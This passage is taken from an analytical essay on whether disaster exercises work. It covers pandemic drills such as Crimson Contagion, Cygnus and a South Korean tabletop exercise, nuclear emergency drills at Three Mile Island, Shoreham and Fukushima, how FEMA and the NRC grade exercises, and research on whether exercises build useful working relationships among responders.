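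In 2020 the same states were competing for the same equipment. In September, GAO was still recommending that HHS and FEMA help states track their supply requests. HHS and FEMA's parent department objected to the first draft of GAO's report. GAO (2020) explained that protective equipment and testing supplies ran short because global demand was high and American factories made very little of either. HHS had given the same explanation after the exercise, warning that the country lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough vaccines, masks, needles and syringes, and that other countries would keep their own supplies.

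Some of these matches are more impressive than others. Roles are unclear in almost every large exercise and almost every real emergency, so that finding predicts very little. The findings about unanswered requests and missing factories are much more specific. An official who read them in January 2020 would have known which problems to fix, or at least what to buy.

Crimson Contagion did not cover the most damaging early failure. CDC sent laboratories a faulty coronavirus test in early February 2020, and regulators did not let many other laboratories use their own tests until the end of the month. The exercise began on day 47 of its simulated outbreak, which in the real pandemic would have been 7 March, so its players never had to find the first cases.

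### What officials could have repaired by January 2020

The functional exercise ended five months before the first American case. The final report's covering letter is dated 9 December 2019, but HHS finished the report in January 2020. HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that Covid-19 arrived before they could act on the findings.

That defence is good for some findings and poor for others. The table lists several repairs HHS recommended. The last column gives a judgement of whether each was feasible, based on who would have had to act.

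| Fault in the exercise | Recommended repair | Who had to act | Feasible in five months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for supplies came in as essays | Adopt a standard form, such as the one FEMA already used | HHS | Yes |
| States did not know which federal calls to join | Publish a schedule giving each call's purpose and audience | HHS and FEMA | Yes |
| The White House received two rival briefings | Use the single template that staff had already written | HHS and FEMA | Yes |
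| States did not know how they could spend federal grants in an emergency | Issue written guidance | HHS and CDC | Yes |
| HHS could not direct other departments | Change the policy by executive order or new law | White House or Congress | Possibly |
| No money was immediately available | Create a $10 billion contingency fund | Congress | Unlikely |
| American factories could not make enough supplies | Invest in manufacturing | Congress and industry | No |

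The cheap repairs would have saved time for people who had very little of it, but they wouldn't have produced any masks. The repairs that might have changed the number of deaths needed money and years. So if the government first learned of the most serious faults in August 2019, having only five months to fix them is a fair excuse.

Think Global Health argues that Crimson Contagion revealed a failure of preparation going back twenty years, across administrations of both parties. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the White House aide Christopher Kirchhoff wrote a review that found confusion about travel restrictions and poor use of protective equipment, and recommended fixes for each department. Few of the major problems he found led to action, according to Pulse Uganda.

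Agencies did act on some lessons. When officials revised the federal plan for biological incidents in 2017, they incorporated lessons from Ebola and Zika. The White House said that it had responded to Crimson Contagion with an executive order on influenza vaccines in September 2019, but better influenza vaccines would not have helped against a coronavirus. GAO's auditors chose the 19 reports by judgement and did not check whether agencies had carried out each recommendation, so they showed that the same types of problem kept returning, but not that nobody had tried to fix them.

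### Event 201

The Johns Hopkins centre held Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Fifteen people from business, government and public health took part, including George Gao, the head of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million people in 18 months.

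The players in Event 201 discussed medical supplies, travel and trade, the financial damage, and false information online. In January 2020 the organisers published seven recommendations, mostly for closer planning between governments and companies. By then the real coronavirus was already spreading. No institution had time to act, so the exercise cannot show whether any would have done so with more time.

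The exercise has attracted attention, and many conspiracy theories, because it featured a coronavirus. The organisers chose one because two others had caused deadly outbreaks since 2002, which also worried many scientists. Gao's presence is more informative than the choice of virus. Within three months, the agency he led was the one closest to the outbreak, yet the Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. A player who learns more about pandemics from an exercise may not have the authority to use that knowledge.

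### Winter Willow, Alice and Cygnus

British exercises left a clearer record because a public inquiry heard evidence about them under oath. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, on preparedness, in July 2024.

More than 5,000 people took part in Winter Willow, a British national exercise for pandemic influenza in early 2007. Afterwards, officials wanted clearer communication between central government and local responders. In February 2016 health officials ran Exercise Alice, a much smaller tabletop exercise about Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. Participants asked for better supplies of protective equipment and training in its use, a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, and a better system for handling data on patients' contacts. They also wanted to learn from South Korea, where MERS had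 killed 38 people the year before. In early 2020 many British hospitals and care homes had too little protective equipment, and the country had no system for tracing contacts on the scale it needed.

Exercise Cygnus followed in October 2016. Public Health England ran it for the health department over three days, with about 950 participants, and ministers held mock emergency meetings. The scenario was severe influenza in its seventh week, with up to half the population infected and between 200,000 and 400,000 people dead. The report concluded that Britain's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One concerned social care, which would struggle to look after patients discharged to free hospital beds. In spring 2020 English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients to care homes, many without a test.

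The Inquiry heard that officials had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons by June 2020. Ministers had set up a board to act on Cygnus, but its work largely stopped for about a year from late 2018 because the government needed staff to prepare for a no-deal Brexit. Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy dated from 2011, concentrated on influenza, and assumed that the government would manage the effects of a virus rather than stop it from spreading. She found that better preparation could have avoided some of the deaths and costs.

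Completing every Cygnus lesson would have improved Britain's ability to deal with many sick and dying people, but would have added little on testing, border controls or lockdowns. Cygnus simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, which doesn't call for those measures. Alice addressed part of that gap, but it had far fewer participants and less influence. Institutions can therefore fail by neglecting an exercise's findings, or by acting on the findings of an exercise that tested the wrong things.

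One change made after Cygnus clearly worked. Officials drafted a bill giving the government emergency powers in an influenza pandemic. When Covid-19 arrived, they adapted the draft, and Parliament passed it as the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. Writing such a bill from scratch would have taken much longer.

### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended that the four governments of the United Kingdom hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish what they find and what they will do about it. Exercise Pegasus, which ran in stages from September to November 2025, was the first exercise on that scale since Cygnus. The government called it the largest pandemic simulation in British history. Ministers and officials from all four nations worked through the emergence of a disease, attempts to contain it, and the management of a widespread outbreak. The government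 planned a further stage on recovery.

The scenario used a new enterovirus, from the family that includes poliovirus, instead of influenza. It also began with the emergence of the disease, so players had to take the early decisions that Cygnus had skipped. These changes address Hallett's criticism of scenario and timing, but only a later check of each recommendation could show whether departments act on the findings better than they did after Cygnus.

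### Evidence that the warnings helped

Some participants in Crimson Contagion say that it improved their response. In *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, a podcast from the American research organisation CNA, Chris Emory, who ran health emergency management for New Mexico, and Cynthia Holmes, who coordinated the state's public information, discuss how lessons from the exercise shaped what the state did. Both were in a position to know, but they are judging their own work, and nobody has compared New Mexico with similar states that did not take part. GAO interviewed officials from ten states, including both participants and non-participants, and those from five states said they had felt underprepared.

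Connecticut's health department gave a less enthusiastic account. According to *CDC Drill Revealed Problems with Pandemic Response Last Year* (Altimari, 2020), the department had sent dozens of people to the exercise, and many of them were leading the response by March 2020. Av Harris, the department's spokesman, called the exercise a learning experience but named two problems that had not come up in it: child care for health workers and emergency crews, and communication with staff who worked from home.

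Working from home had in fact come up in the exercise. HHS reported that participating organisations had too few laptops, slow connections, limits on how many staff could log in remotely, and little training in remote work. Harris had evidently not encountered these problems in his part of the exercise, and HHS had not yet published its report when he spoke. Participants in a very large exercise see only a small part of it and depend on the after-action report to learn about the rest.

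South Korea provides the best evidence against the critics. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen infectious disease specialists at the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention held a tabletop exercise. In their scenario, a Korean family develops pneumonia after a trip to China, where doctors have seen cases of an unidentified disease. The disease spreads to the family's colleagues and to medical staff. The specialists worked out how to identify the pathogen and its origin, and how to test patients.

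South Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January, about the same time as the United States. Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the exercise, told Reuters in March that it had saved a lot of time in developing a test and identifying the virus. Regulators approved the first commercial test on 4 February, and within weeks laboratories were testing more than 10,000 people a day.

Most of this speed had other causes. The MERS outbreak of 2015 embarrassed the government, which then changed the law so that regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency, and companies were ready to make them. An exercise five weeks before the first case could not have created any of this, and nobody has measured how many days it saved. Lee's claim is still credible, because it concerns a specific piece of work that the specialists needed in January and had already started in December.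 They could also act on their findings without persuading anybody else, whereas the people who found in Crimson Contagion that the United States lacked mask factories could not build them.

### Prediction, repair and political attention

The word "warning" covers three things that went differently in these exercises.

The exercises predicted the broad outline of the pandemic better than its details. Organisers correctly expected a respiratory virus from abroad, equipment shortages and disputes over authority, but were less successful at anticipating what made Covid-19 unusual. One state official told GAO that nobody had practised for a long emergency with high unemployment. Another said that an exercise with severe shortages and no vaccine would have been useful. Of the 28 exercises whose reports listed the abilities they tested, none listed supply chain security. The number of exercises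 also makes it look easier in hindsight to have known which warnings to act on. Of the 71 exercises whose subject GAO could identify, 24 concerned deliberate attacks and 12 concerned animals or plants, so taking every warning equally seriously would have meant spending much of the money on other threats.

Governments fixed only some of the problems the exercises exposed, and the fixes that worked were mostly small. British officials drafted a bill and Korean specialists developed a testing method. FEMA and HHS seated staff together during Covid-19, which homeland security officials described to GAO as progress since the 2009 influenza pandemic. Larger fixes needed money from people who had not taken part in the exercises. Record-keeping was also poor. GAO could obtain after-action reports or similar documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises, and for some of the others agencies said they had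 written no report or could not find one. After the White House issued a new biodefence strategy in October 2022, GAO still reported that preparedness needed strengthening.

Some officials took the threat of a pandemic seriously, but political attention was hard to sustain. In January 2017 the outgoing Obama administration ran a pandemic influenza exercise for about 30 incoming officials of the Trump administration. Lisa Monaco, who organised it as Obama's homeland security adviser, was impressed by how seriously her successor, Tom Bossert, took the threat. In 2018 John Bolton, the new national security adviser, removed Bossert and merged the White House's global health security office into one that dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Bolton maintained that global health remained a priority. By the time Covid-19 reached the United States, almost all the senior officials from the 2017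 exercise had left the government. The president told reporters that "nobody knew" there would be a pandemic on this scale.

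## The case that exercises produce false confidence: nuclear plant drills

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that organisations plan for some disasters they have no idea how to control, and that these plans, which he calls "fantasy documents", serve mainly to persuade the public that experts are in charge. His examples include the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear attack. When a congressional committee examined it in the early 1980s, members asked who would be left to write letters. He also cites plans to rebuild society after a nuclear war, to collect ten million gallons of oil from the sea and to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear meltdown.

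Clarke argues that managers make a plan for an unfamiliar disaster believable by claiming that the disaster resembles a familiar one. Guillén (2001), in a review of Clarke's *Mission Improbable*, gives the example of electricity companies, which often deal with storms but rarely with reactor accidents. They copy their nuclear plans from storm plans that have worked, which makes an unknown danger look like a manageable risk. Clarke doesn't blame only the companies, because regulators, courts, local governments and protest groups also help shape the plans. He thinks planning can be useful, and he describes disasters that realistic plans made less harmful.

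Clarke wrote mostly about plans, but the argument also applies to exercises. An exercise usually tests whether people can carry out a plan, so it can go well even if the plan rests on a false assumption. Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke sometimes suggests fantasy plans change nothing, and at other times that they make organisations less vigilant. Exercises would be worse than doing nothing only if the second claim is true. Evidence for that claim would be a company or regulator that took less care, or turned down better preparation, because existing plans and drills had reassured it.

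### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 am on 28 March 1979, equipment failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened as designed to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed.

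Emergency pumps started automatically to keep the core under water. But the operators had learned to watch the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and never to let the tank fill completely. With the valve open, that level rose even though the reactor was losing water, so the operators cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and much of the core overheated. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the full flow would have prevented the damage even with the valve stuck open.

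The Kemeny commission found that training had prepared the operators for a different accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American plants, concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, to which machines must respond because people are too slow. It also asked licence applicants to analyse only single failures. The operators had trained on a simulator owned by the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox. It could not show the pressuriser level rising while pressure fell, which was the combination that misled them.

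The operators' training had nevertheless met the NRC's standard, and Three Mile Island's candidates scored above the national average in licensing examinations. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass if the overall average was high enough. According to the President's Commission, the company tended to treat a pass as proof of satisfactory training. This is good evidence of false confidence, because high scores gave managers reason to think their operators were ready when nobody had tested them on this kind of accident.

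The people who designed the training also had warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant that also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer asked for clear instructions to operators 13 months before the Pennsylvania accident, but the company issued none. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review of eight investigations, reports that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. So the training was poor partly because people neglected the lessons of real events, as British officials later neglected those of Cygnus.

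The NRC required the company to plan for emergencies only within two miles of the plant, and Pennsylvania required planning within five. None of the communities within five miles had an emergency plan, and the county plans lacked evacuation details. During the accident, NRC officials considered evacuating people up to 20 miles from the plant, so local officials hurriedly wrote plans for 10 and 20 miles. The NRC expected to give a few hours' notice, but hospital administrators said they would need much longer to move their patients.

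On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. An estimated 144,000 people left, according to later surveys. Very little radiation escaped, and the President's Commission found that the main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress.

Clarke's theory partly fits this case. The commission found evidence that the NRC had given emergency planning a low priority, partly because officials trusted the reactors' safeguards and partly because they did not want to worry the public. But Clarke describes organisations that reassure the public by producing elaborate plans, whereas the NRC did very little planning.

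### How American regulators grade an exercise

In 1980 Congress directed the NRC to make emergency preparedness a condition for licensing nuclear plants. The NRC and FEMA then agreed on 16 planning standards, including ones for public warnings and medical care. Detailed evacuation plans now cover the area within about ten miles of each plant. The NRC also came to require a simulator that matches each plant's own control room, so that crews can practise handling slow and confusing failures.

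Each plant holds a joint exercise with state and local governments every two years. FEMA's *Federal Assistance for Offsite Radiological Emergency Preparedness and Planning* (2025) describes part of the process, which runs roughly as follows.

1. State, local and company officials meet to develop a scenario and negotiate an "extent of play" agreement, which sets out what each organisation will do and what it will only simulate. They might agree, for example, that some bus drivers will describe their evacuation routes instead of driving them.
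2. On the day, the plant's crew responds to a developing fault. It has 15 minutes to classify the emergency once the readings show that one exists, then 15 minutes to notify state and local governments. It also recommends how to protect the public. State or local officials decide whether people should shelter or leave, then practise warning them.
3. NRC inspectors watch the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluators watch the governments outside. FEMA grades six areas: managing the emergency, deciding on protective actions, carrying them out, measuring radiation, informing the public, and running support facilities. It adopted these in 2001 in place of 34 earlier items, according to the notice *Radiological Emergency Preparedness*, by FEMA.
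4. The company holds its own critique. Under an inspection procedure that the NRC issued in July 2026, inspectors observe this as well as the exercise, and check the company's record of correcting earlier weaknesses. A serious error that the company fails to notice counts against it more than one it finds itself.
5. FEMA sorts the faults outside the plant by seriousness. A Level 1 finding could mean that the authorities cannot adequately protect people nearby. A Level 2 finding is a poor performance that would not endanger the public by itself. If the written plan is wrong, evaluators record a plan issue.
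6. FEMA presents preliminary findings at a public meeting. For a 2026 exercise in Pennsylvania and Maryland, it promised to send its evaluation to the NRC within 90 days and publish the final report after about 120, according to Southern Maryland News Net's *FEMA to Evaluate Readiness of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*.
7. The responsible government must correct a Level 1 finding within 120 days and demonstrate the correction, usually in a further drill. It normally has until the next two-yearly exercise to correct a Level 2 finding. If the NRC decides that preparedness around a plant no longer gives "reasonable assurance" of protecting the public, and the faults remain four months later, it must consider shutting down the reactor.

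If a county sounded its sirens 40 minutes late because the only person with the activation code was at lunch, an evaluator would see the delay and FEMA would probably classify it as a Level 1 finding. The county might then give the code to every duty officer, and an evaluator would watch one of them sound the sirens in a second drill. By contrast, after the Winchester Accord exercise, nobody had to check that Greater Manchester Police gave its duty officer fewer tasks, and nobody could withhold a licence if it did not.

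These rules solve much of the problem of unheeded warnings, but they do less to correct false assumptions. The organisations being graded know the exercise date in advance, help to write the scenario, and negotiate which actions they will perform. For years, scenarios usually ended in a large release of radiation, so players could guess what was coming. The NRC changed its rules in 2011 to require more variety, and FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2015) includes guidance for exercises with little or no release.

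A more serious weakness is that the evaluators mainly judge whether people carried out the plan. In a real accident, many more people may flee than officials tell to leave, as happened in 1979. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists criticises federal guidelines for not accounting for this "shadow evacuation", and asks whether teachers and nurses with children of their own would stay at work. An exercise cannot show how many people would flee or whether staff would stay, because nobody taking part is frightened.

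Independent evaluators can still find serious faults in an exercise rather than offer reassurance. The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of the 2025 Full-Scale Emergency Management Exercise* (2026) covers the Savannah River Site, a government nuclear complex in South Carolina that is outside the commercial plants' system. Assessors found that the site could respond to hazards but had significant weaknesses in classifying the emergency and giving timely, accurate notifications. The main contractor also failed to reconsider whether to evacuate workers from the most dangerous area as conditions changed. The assessors warned that these faults could impair the response to a real emergency until they were fixed.

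### Shoreham and the exercise that failed to reassure

Clarke's Long Island example comes from the Shoreham nuclear plant, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. In 1983 Suffolk County concluded that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in planning. New York State supported the county. The Long Island Lighting Company, which owned the plant, then wrote its own plan, in which its employees would direct traffic and do other jobs normally done by police and local officials.

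FEMA evaluated an exercise of this plan in February 1986. Frank Petrone, its regional director, wrote that without the state and county taking part, he could not give reasonable assurance that people would be safe. He resigned that April after his superiors told him to remove the statement. A licensing board later ruled that the exercise had revealed fundamental flaws in the plan. The company held another exercise in 1988, and the NRC granted a full licence in 1989. By then the company had agreed to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

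Shoreham is Clarke's best American case because there was strong pressure to produce a favourable finding about an evacuation that the local government considered impossible. But the first exercise made the plan less credible, because an evaluator recorded that essential participants were missing and opponents could use the results in a legal hearing. An exercise that outsiders can inspect is a poor way to maintain false confidence in a plan, though officials at Shoreham tried to use one that way.

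### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three of the six reactors were running. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded most of the plant's backup generators. In the control room for Units 1 and 2, the batteries failed too, so operators worked by torchlight and could not read the water level in the reactors.

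Outside power took nine days to return to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Under Japan's 1990 safety guidelines, designers did not have to consider a long loss of all alternating current, because somebody could be expected to repair the lines or generators. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had based its severe-accident procedures on the assumption that the batteries and instruments would work and that a neighbouring reactor could supply electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded in 2015 that operators had not received suitable training or taken part in relevant severe-accident exercises. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament found that parts of the diagrams in the severe-accident manual were missing.

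The United States also made this mistake. Under a 1988 rule, most American plants had to show only that they could cope with a total blackout for four or eight hours.

Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools a reactor without pumps by sending its steam through a tank of water. It started automatically after the earthquake. Operators stopped and restarted it by hand because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed, and the condenser was off when the tsunami arrived. Losing battery power also made other valves in the system close automatically. A government committee chaired by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura found that nobody on the shift had ever operated the condenser in a real event.

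The operators suspected within hours that the condenser was not working properly. When some indicator lights came back that evening, they opened two valves, saw a little steam, and soon closed one of them again because they feared that the condenser had run out of water. Staff in the emergency centre on the same site did not realise there was a problem, and Masao Yoshida, the plant's superintendent, believed until nearly midnight that the condenser was cooling the reactor. TEPCO later estimated that fuel damage had begun before 7 pm. Knowing that the condenser was not cooling the reactor might not have saved Unit 1, because some of the closed valves were out of reach, but it would have given Yoshida a reason to pump in water from fire engines sooner.

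A drill in which the batteries failed might have taught staff to suspect the condenser. TEPCO had not run one because its planners did not think this could happen. That is close to what Clarke describes, but it does not show that successful drills caused the complacency. The company and its regulators may already have been complacent and designed the drills accordingly.

The emergency plans outside the plant failed as well. The national government had held a large nuclear exercise every year since 2000, but the Diet's commission found that the exercises did not prepare participants for a severe accident or one combined with a natural disaster. Officials were supposed to manage the response from an off-site centre about five kilometres from the plant. The earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications, the building had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and staff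 abandoned it within days.

The government extended the evacuation zone from 3 km on the first evening to 10 km the next morning and 20 km that night. In the commission's survey of evacuees, only about a fifth of residents in the plant's host towns knew of the accident when the first national order came. Many people moved several times, and some unknowingly moved to places with more radiation. Schools on the coast had practised escaping a tsunami, but the hospitals near the plant had no workable plan for moving bedridden patients tens of kilometres. The commission found that at least 60 hospital patients and care-home residents had died in connection with the evacuation by the end of March.

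The strongest evidence for Clarke comes from Niigata, another Japanese prefecture, where an earthquake had damaged TEPCO's plant in 2007. In 2010 the prefecture planned to rehearse an earthquake and a nuclear accident together. According to a private Japanese inquiry, the national nuclear regulator advised that this would cause residents unnecessary anxiety, and the prefecture replaced the earthquake with heavy snow. Officials gave up a more realistic exercise to reassure the public, only months before a similar combination of disasters.

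### Fukushima Daini

Fukushima Daini, another TEPCO plant about 12 km to the south, had four reactors running that afternoon. The tsunami disabled the pumps that carried heat from three of them to the sea. About 200 workers laid roughly nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to connect the pumps to working power supplies. They had about two days to do a job that would normally take weeks with machinery. The superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, changed the order of work when pressure in one unit rose faster than expected. All four reactors were in cold shutdown by 15 March.

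Nobody had practised laying the cable. Most of the difference between the two plants probably came from luck, since Daini kept one outside power line and still had light and working instruments in its control rooms. Its operators could therefore follow procedures they knew, using steam-driven pumps first and switching to other water supplies as pressure fell. Hatamura's committee noted that they checked the next supply worked before they stopped using the current one. At Daiichi's Unit 3, operators stopped a pump before they had another way to get water into the reactor.

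Training may explain some of that difference, but the same company ran both plants with much the same training programme. Unit 3's operators had also spent a day and a half with failing batteries. The more cautious conclusion is that practised procedures help if the instruments still work, and that Daini's staff could improvise because they could see what was happening.

Some corrective actions clearly helped at Daiichi, but they were prompted by a real disaster rather than a drill. After the 2007 earthquake in Niigata, TEPCO bought fire engines and built earthquake-resistant emergency centres at its plants. Daiichi's centre opened in July 2010, and staff worked there throughout the accident. The fire engines eventually put water into the reactors.

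### Evidence that regulated exercises help

The NRC tracks how often each plant's staff classify emergencies, notify governments and recommend protective actions correctly and on time. Defenders of the American system can cite the results, since plants generally exceed the 90% needed for the best rating. But most of the actions it counts take place in drills, so the figure mainly measures how well staff perform in drills. Operators at Three Mile Island had high examination marks before the accident there, which is a reason not to rely on the figure to predict performance in a real emergency.

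Records of ordinary operation are better evidence about simulators. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Better training, equipment and maintenance probably all contributed, and their effects are hard to separate.

In December 1982 a tank exploded at a Union Carbide plant in Taft, Louisiana, and local officials evacuated about 17,000 people using the plan they had prepared for Waterford, a nuclear plant under construction nearby. They would probably have had no comparable plan without the rules that followed Three Mile Island. The evacuation is consistent with Clarke's argument, because he thinks organisations can plan for familiar disasters such as chemical accidents.

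The same difficulty affects research on shadow evacuations. A 2005 Sandia National Laboratories study for the NRC examined 50 large American evacuations and found that people outside the official zone also left in about a third of them, but seldom held up traffic. The evacuations followed storms, fires, chemical leaks and similar events. Clarke and the planners disagree about whether people would behave the same way around a damaged reactor, and Three Mile Island suggests that many more would leave. No American plant has since had an accident that tested the ten-mile plans.

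Japan changed its exercises considerably after 2011. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, took over in 2012 and required plants to prepare for long blackouts with equipment such as mobile generators and pumps. It also evaluates the companies' drills and encourages them not to tell participants the scenario in advance. Detailed emergency planning now covers the area within about 30 km of each plant. The national exercise resumed in October 2013 at the Sendai plant in southern Japan, with a scenario that combined an earthquake and a loss of cooling.

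An earthquake on the Noto peninsula on 1 January 2024 blocked most of the planned evacuation routes around the Shika nuclear plant, which had been idle since 2011, and destroyed many of the houses where people were supposed to shelter. No dangerous release occurred, but if one had, residents could not have followed the plan, no matter how often officials had rehearsed it.

### Exercises mistaken for real events

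Exercises can also confuse people directly. On 11 September 2001, staff at the north-eastern air defence headquarters in New York State were taking part in a large military exercise when a civilian controller reported a hijacked aircraft. "Is this real-world or exercise?" one of them asked. The controller said it was real, and the question delayed the response by only seconds. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, speeded up the response because extra staff were on duty. Confusion did more harm in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, when a supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran an unannounced missile drill during a change of shift. The recorded message included the word "exercise", but also the phrase "this is not a drill". A warning officer, who later said he had believed the attack was real, sent a real alert to phones across the state telling people to take shelter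 from an incoming missile. The software let one person send it without a colleague's approval, and the agency had not prepared a message to withdraw a false alarm. The correction reached phones 38 minutes later.

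## The case that exercises matter for the relationships they build

Even an exercise based on a mistaken plan, as Japan's nuclear drills were before 2011, can introduce a fire commander to the railway controller she will have to call in a real emergency. Some disaster researchers think such introductions are the most useful thing an exercise produces. They think the scenario, whether a flood or a chlorine leak, hardly matters as long as the people who will need one another practise together.

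The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, argued for decades that a written plan matters less than planning itself, during which organisations learn about each other and make informal contacts. Naim Kapucu, who studied the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, emphasises the people who carry information between organisations that otherwise have little contact.

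### How acquaintance could speed up a response

Suppose chlorine is drifting towards a railway line and the fire commander wants the trains stopped. The local station manager cannot stop them, but a controller in another city can. If the commander met the controller in an exercise, she knows whom to call and has a number that somebody answers at night.

She also has to know what the railway can do. If the controller needs half an hour to stop traffic on that line, she should keep her crews off it until the trains have stopped.

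Commanders from different emergency services must mean the same thing by the same words. *Exploring the relationship between shared identity and interoperability* (Davidson, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes British commanders talking through a shooting at a restaurant. A fire officer intended to send crews in once the scene was "clear". The police also used the word, but would not have let the crews near the building, and an ambulance officer had to ask them what they meant by it.

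Finally, the controller must be willing to act on a telephone call. Stopping trains is expensive and strands passengers, so he might ask a stranger for written confirmation or consult his manager first. If he spent a day working with the caller in March, he is more likely to stop the trains and do the paperwork later. CNA (2016) studied supply networks that include military and aid organisations and found that lack of trust had delayed or halted responses.

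A good telephone directory and a list of each agency's equipment would cover contacts and resources at almost no cost. The case for exercises depends more on whether they help people discover misunderstandings by talking and learn whom to trust by working together.

### Acquaintance in real wildfires

Large wildfires are a good test of whether relationships matter, because they happen every year and bring together local and outside agencies. In *Communication under Fire*, Nowell and Steelman (2015) mapped who communicated with whom during three fires in the western United States. Responders who already knew each other communicated more often and with fewer problems. Knowing each other beforehand had a stronger effect than belonging to the same kind of organisation or doing the same kind of job.

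*Communication Under Fire* (2016), a summary for fire managers from the Northwest Fire Science Consortium, reports that communication was worst between people who had similar jobs or affiliations but did not know each other. It was even worse than between strangers who had neither in common. The summary suggests this is because people assume a colleague in the same line of work sees the situation as they do. If so, a shared vocabulary can mislead people who have never checked that they use it the same way.

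Responders to the 2014 fire in Västmanland, Sweden, and the 2016 fire at Fort McMurray, Canada, also relied heavily on people they already knew. In surveys that asked them to pick their collaborators from a list, between 54% and 82% of the relationships they used dated from before the fires. Two people were more likely to renew an old working relationship if both had worked with the same third person.

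*Choose your collaborators wisely* examined responses to wildfires in the same two countries. Responders reported being more effective when they collaborated with others working on the same task, but the number of collaborators made no difference.

These findings support the claim that knowing colleagues helps, but they provide little evidence about exercises. The researchers measured whether responders knew each other, not whether they had met in an exercise. People who knew many colleagues had probably also fought more fires, which would make them better at communicating anyway.

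### Planned contacts and the contacts people used

If exercises prepare people to call the right person, the contacts they expect to use should resemble the ones they do use. Faas, Velez and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of preference and practice*, tested this with 21 large wildfires in Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington. They asked local officials in 109 counties whom they would turn to as a go-between to connect groups that would otherwise be out of touch. They contacted 1,801 people, and 706 replied. They then asked who had filled the role in the fires.

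About half of the officials' choices fitted the theory that people prefer go-betweens who resemble them, but this preference did not hold during the fires. Faas and colleagues had suggested several reasons to expect a mismatch. For example, a fire chief whom everyone trusts may be too busy fighting the fire to pass messages, and different groups may want different go-betweens. They also cite Choi and Brower, who found that the contacts in official emergency plans often differed from the people responders expected to call.

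This is a problem for exercises designed to introduce each official to one designated contact. It weakens the broader version of the argument less, because an official who has met ten people from other agencies is more likely to know whoever ends up in the role.

Research on Boston gives a more favourable picture of emergency planning. In *What Have We Learned since September 11, 2001?*, Hu, Knox and Kapucu (2014) compared the network of organisations in the city's emergency plan with the network that responded to the 2013 marathon bombing, which they reconstructed from two newspapers, official situation reports and after-action reports. They attribute the timely response to years of planning, frequent contact between organisations through plans, training and exercises, and a communication system shared by the agencies.

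Newspapers and official reports can show that two organisations worked together, but seldom whether the people involved already knew each other. If the real network resembled the plan, responders may simply have followed it. Hu and colleagues also had no other city to compare with Boston, so they could not separate the effect of the exercises from that of the rest of the preparation.

### What joint exercises change for participants

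In an early survey of exercise participants, from 2004, Ronald Perry found that police officers had little confidence in how fire departments organised themselves, and that ambulance staff had only a vague idea of how the police were managed. The officers' confidence and the ambulance staff's understanding both improved after joint exercises, according to Carlström, Berlin and colleagues in *Collaboration Exercises in Emergency Work*. They also cite the public administration scholar Donald Moynihan's finding that participants learn especially well when they discuss an exercise afterwards with people from other organisations.

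Carlström and colleagues pooled answers from 477 participants in 15 Norwegian and Swedish exercises. On a five-point scale, participants gave an average of 3.54 to statements that they had learned something and 3.64 to statements that the exercise was useful for real emergencies. Most said they had learned something new about the other organisations. The reviewers call the result promising but limited. They were reviewing their own studies, so this is not an independent check.

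To look more closely at how relationships form, Davidson and colleagues recruited 24 current and former commanders (15 from fire services, seven from the police and two from ambulance services) and divided them by region into six groups. Each group met online for two one-hour tabletop exercises, one about a flooded primary school and the other about the restaurant shooting. The commanders rated their bond with one another before the exercises and after each one, and rated how well they had worked together.

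Participants' median rating for the bond rose from 5.75 to 6.00 after the first exercise, on a scale with a midpoint of 4, and stayed there after the second. The increase was statistically significant, but there was little room for a larger one. Almost all the participants already knew at least one other member of their group.

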